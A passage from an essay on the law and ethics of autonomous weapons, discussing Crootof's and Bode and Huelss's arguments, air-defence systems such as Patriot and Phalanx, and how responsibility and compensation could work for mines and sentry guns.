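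This is a sensible warning, but the example assumes that a commander has already chosen the target, so it does not show what happens when the machine chooses. Her test also treats soldiers and civilians together, although their interests can conflict. Soldiers who stay near a road to watch a mine increase their own risk and reduce the risk to drivers. Read literally, her test would reject this, yet the duty to take precautions can sometimes require soldiers to accept some extra danger. She probably means the overall risk, but then somebody has to decide how to weigh the risk to soldiers against the risk to civilians.

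A minimum based on existing law also keeps that law's uncertainties, including the dispute about whether Article 57 ever requires a veto. Crootof sees advantages in vague rules, because states can agree on them first and work out the details through practice. She cites the rule against indiscriminate weapons. Campaigners said it already outlawed anti-personnel mines, while the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful in themselves. But this example is weak support for vague rules, because practice did not resolve the dispute. Most states eventually wrote a precise ban, which the United States never joined.

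### Whether practice lowers the standard

All three arguments assume that states form a view about a weapon and then act on it. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that practice can also come first and shape the view. They distinguish between fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, and procedural norms, which concern what works. Engineers and soldiers settle many procedural questions as they design, test and use a weapon, mostly out of public view. People can then come to regard what works as right.

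For example, a navy finds that its gun stops more missiles if nobody has to approve each shot. It trains its crews to let the gun fire without approval, and after some years this becomes standard practice. When diplomats later discuss how much human control is enough, the navy is already using a level of control that nobody debated.

Bode and Huelss think this has happened with air defences. They doubt that an operator can meaningfully supervise the Russian S-400, which can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once. States nevertheless keep such weapons out of the UN debate by calling them "legacy systems". Bode and Huelss claim that the result makes a stricter standard harder to agree on, but not that it is customary law, which requires widespread and uniform practice and a consistently stated belief about what the law is. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative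 Normativity* (Bode, 2023) extends the theory to the training of personnel.

The mechanism is plausible, but they overstate how quietly states accepted these weapons. They write that nobody questioned the use of Patriot after its fatal mistakes. In fact, a British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both criticised how it worked, and the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its approval.

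Practice has also sometimes raised the standard of human control. Buyers of the Super aEgis II asked for safeguards, the Royal Air Force wanted a person to pick Brimstone's targets, and the US Army fielded Spider without its automatic mode. The Super aEgis II and Spider target people directly, which may explain why customers and politicians took more interest in them than in guns that shoot at missiles.

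Excluding old weapons from the talks can also work against the governments that exclude them. A state that says Phalanx has nothing to do with autonomous weapons cannot easily cite Phalanx as proof that autonomous weapons need no human veto. The definition adopted in September 2026 makes old weapons harder to exclude, because it depends on what a system can do and has no exception for age.

### Predictability and responsibility

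A pressure mine and a modern sentry gun are predictable in different ways. People can easily foresee what will trigger a mine, but not who its victim will be. The makers of a gun with image recognition can test how often it mistakes a civilian for a soldier. It may do so far less often than a mine, which doesn't distinguish between them, but the makers may be unable to say which person it will misjudge, or why.

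The mine's simplicity makes it easier to hold someone responsible, at least at first. A soldier who buries one beside a path that villagers use knows what will happen when a villager steps on it, and so cannot blame the weapon. A court could convict that soldier if it counts recklessness as wilful. Holding someone responsible becomes harder with time. After twenty years, nobody may know who laid the mine, and those who did may have had good reason to think the area would stay empty.

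Suppose a well-trained operator switches on a well-tested sentry gun, and on its first day it shoots a surrendering soldier because of a fault that no test had revealed. Crootof argues that international criminal law punishes only wilful acts, so it could not hold anyone liable, including the operator, the commander and the programmer. She therefore rejects Human Rights Watch's 2016 suggestion that a duty of meaningful human control would close this gap.

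She is right if control means only an informed decision to switch the gun on. A veto changes the case somewhat, because an operator in approval mode who sees raised hands and fires anyway has committed a wilful act that a court can judge. The gap also exists for human soldiers, since a soldier who kills a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake has not committed a war crime.

Kakko imagines a person and a machine that each make the right choice 99 times out of 100. Kakko suggests that the person adds nothing to the accuracy, but that somebody has to answer for the remaining mistake, and a machine cannot. This understates the value of a human veto. If the two made their mistakes independently and the gun fired only when both agreed, a person who should be spared would be wrongly shot once in 10,000 cases instead of once in 100. About 2 per cent of justified shots would also be blocked.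 Automation bias makes the real benefit smaller, because an operator who trusts the machine tends to repeat its mistakes.

It would be unfair to keep a person beside the gun mainly to have someone to blame. Crootof uses the term "human rubber stamp" for an operator who presses the button without understanding why, and says such a person is probably a scapegoat. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand came close to being a scapegoat.

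Crootof proposes "war torts", under which states would pay compensation for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. This would suit mines too, since a villager who loses a leg needs treatment and an income whether or not anyone can find the soldier who laid the mine. The system would need good records, which *Amended Protocol II* already requires for mines. For a sentry gun, the records would show who switched it on, in which mode, and what the operator could see before each shot.
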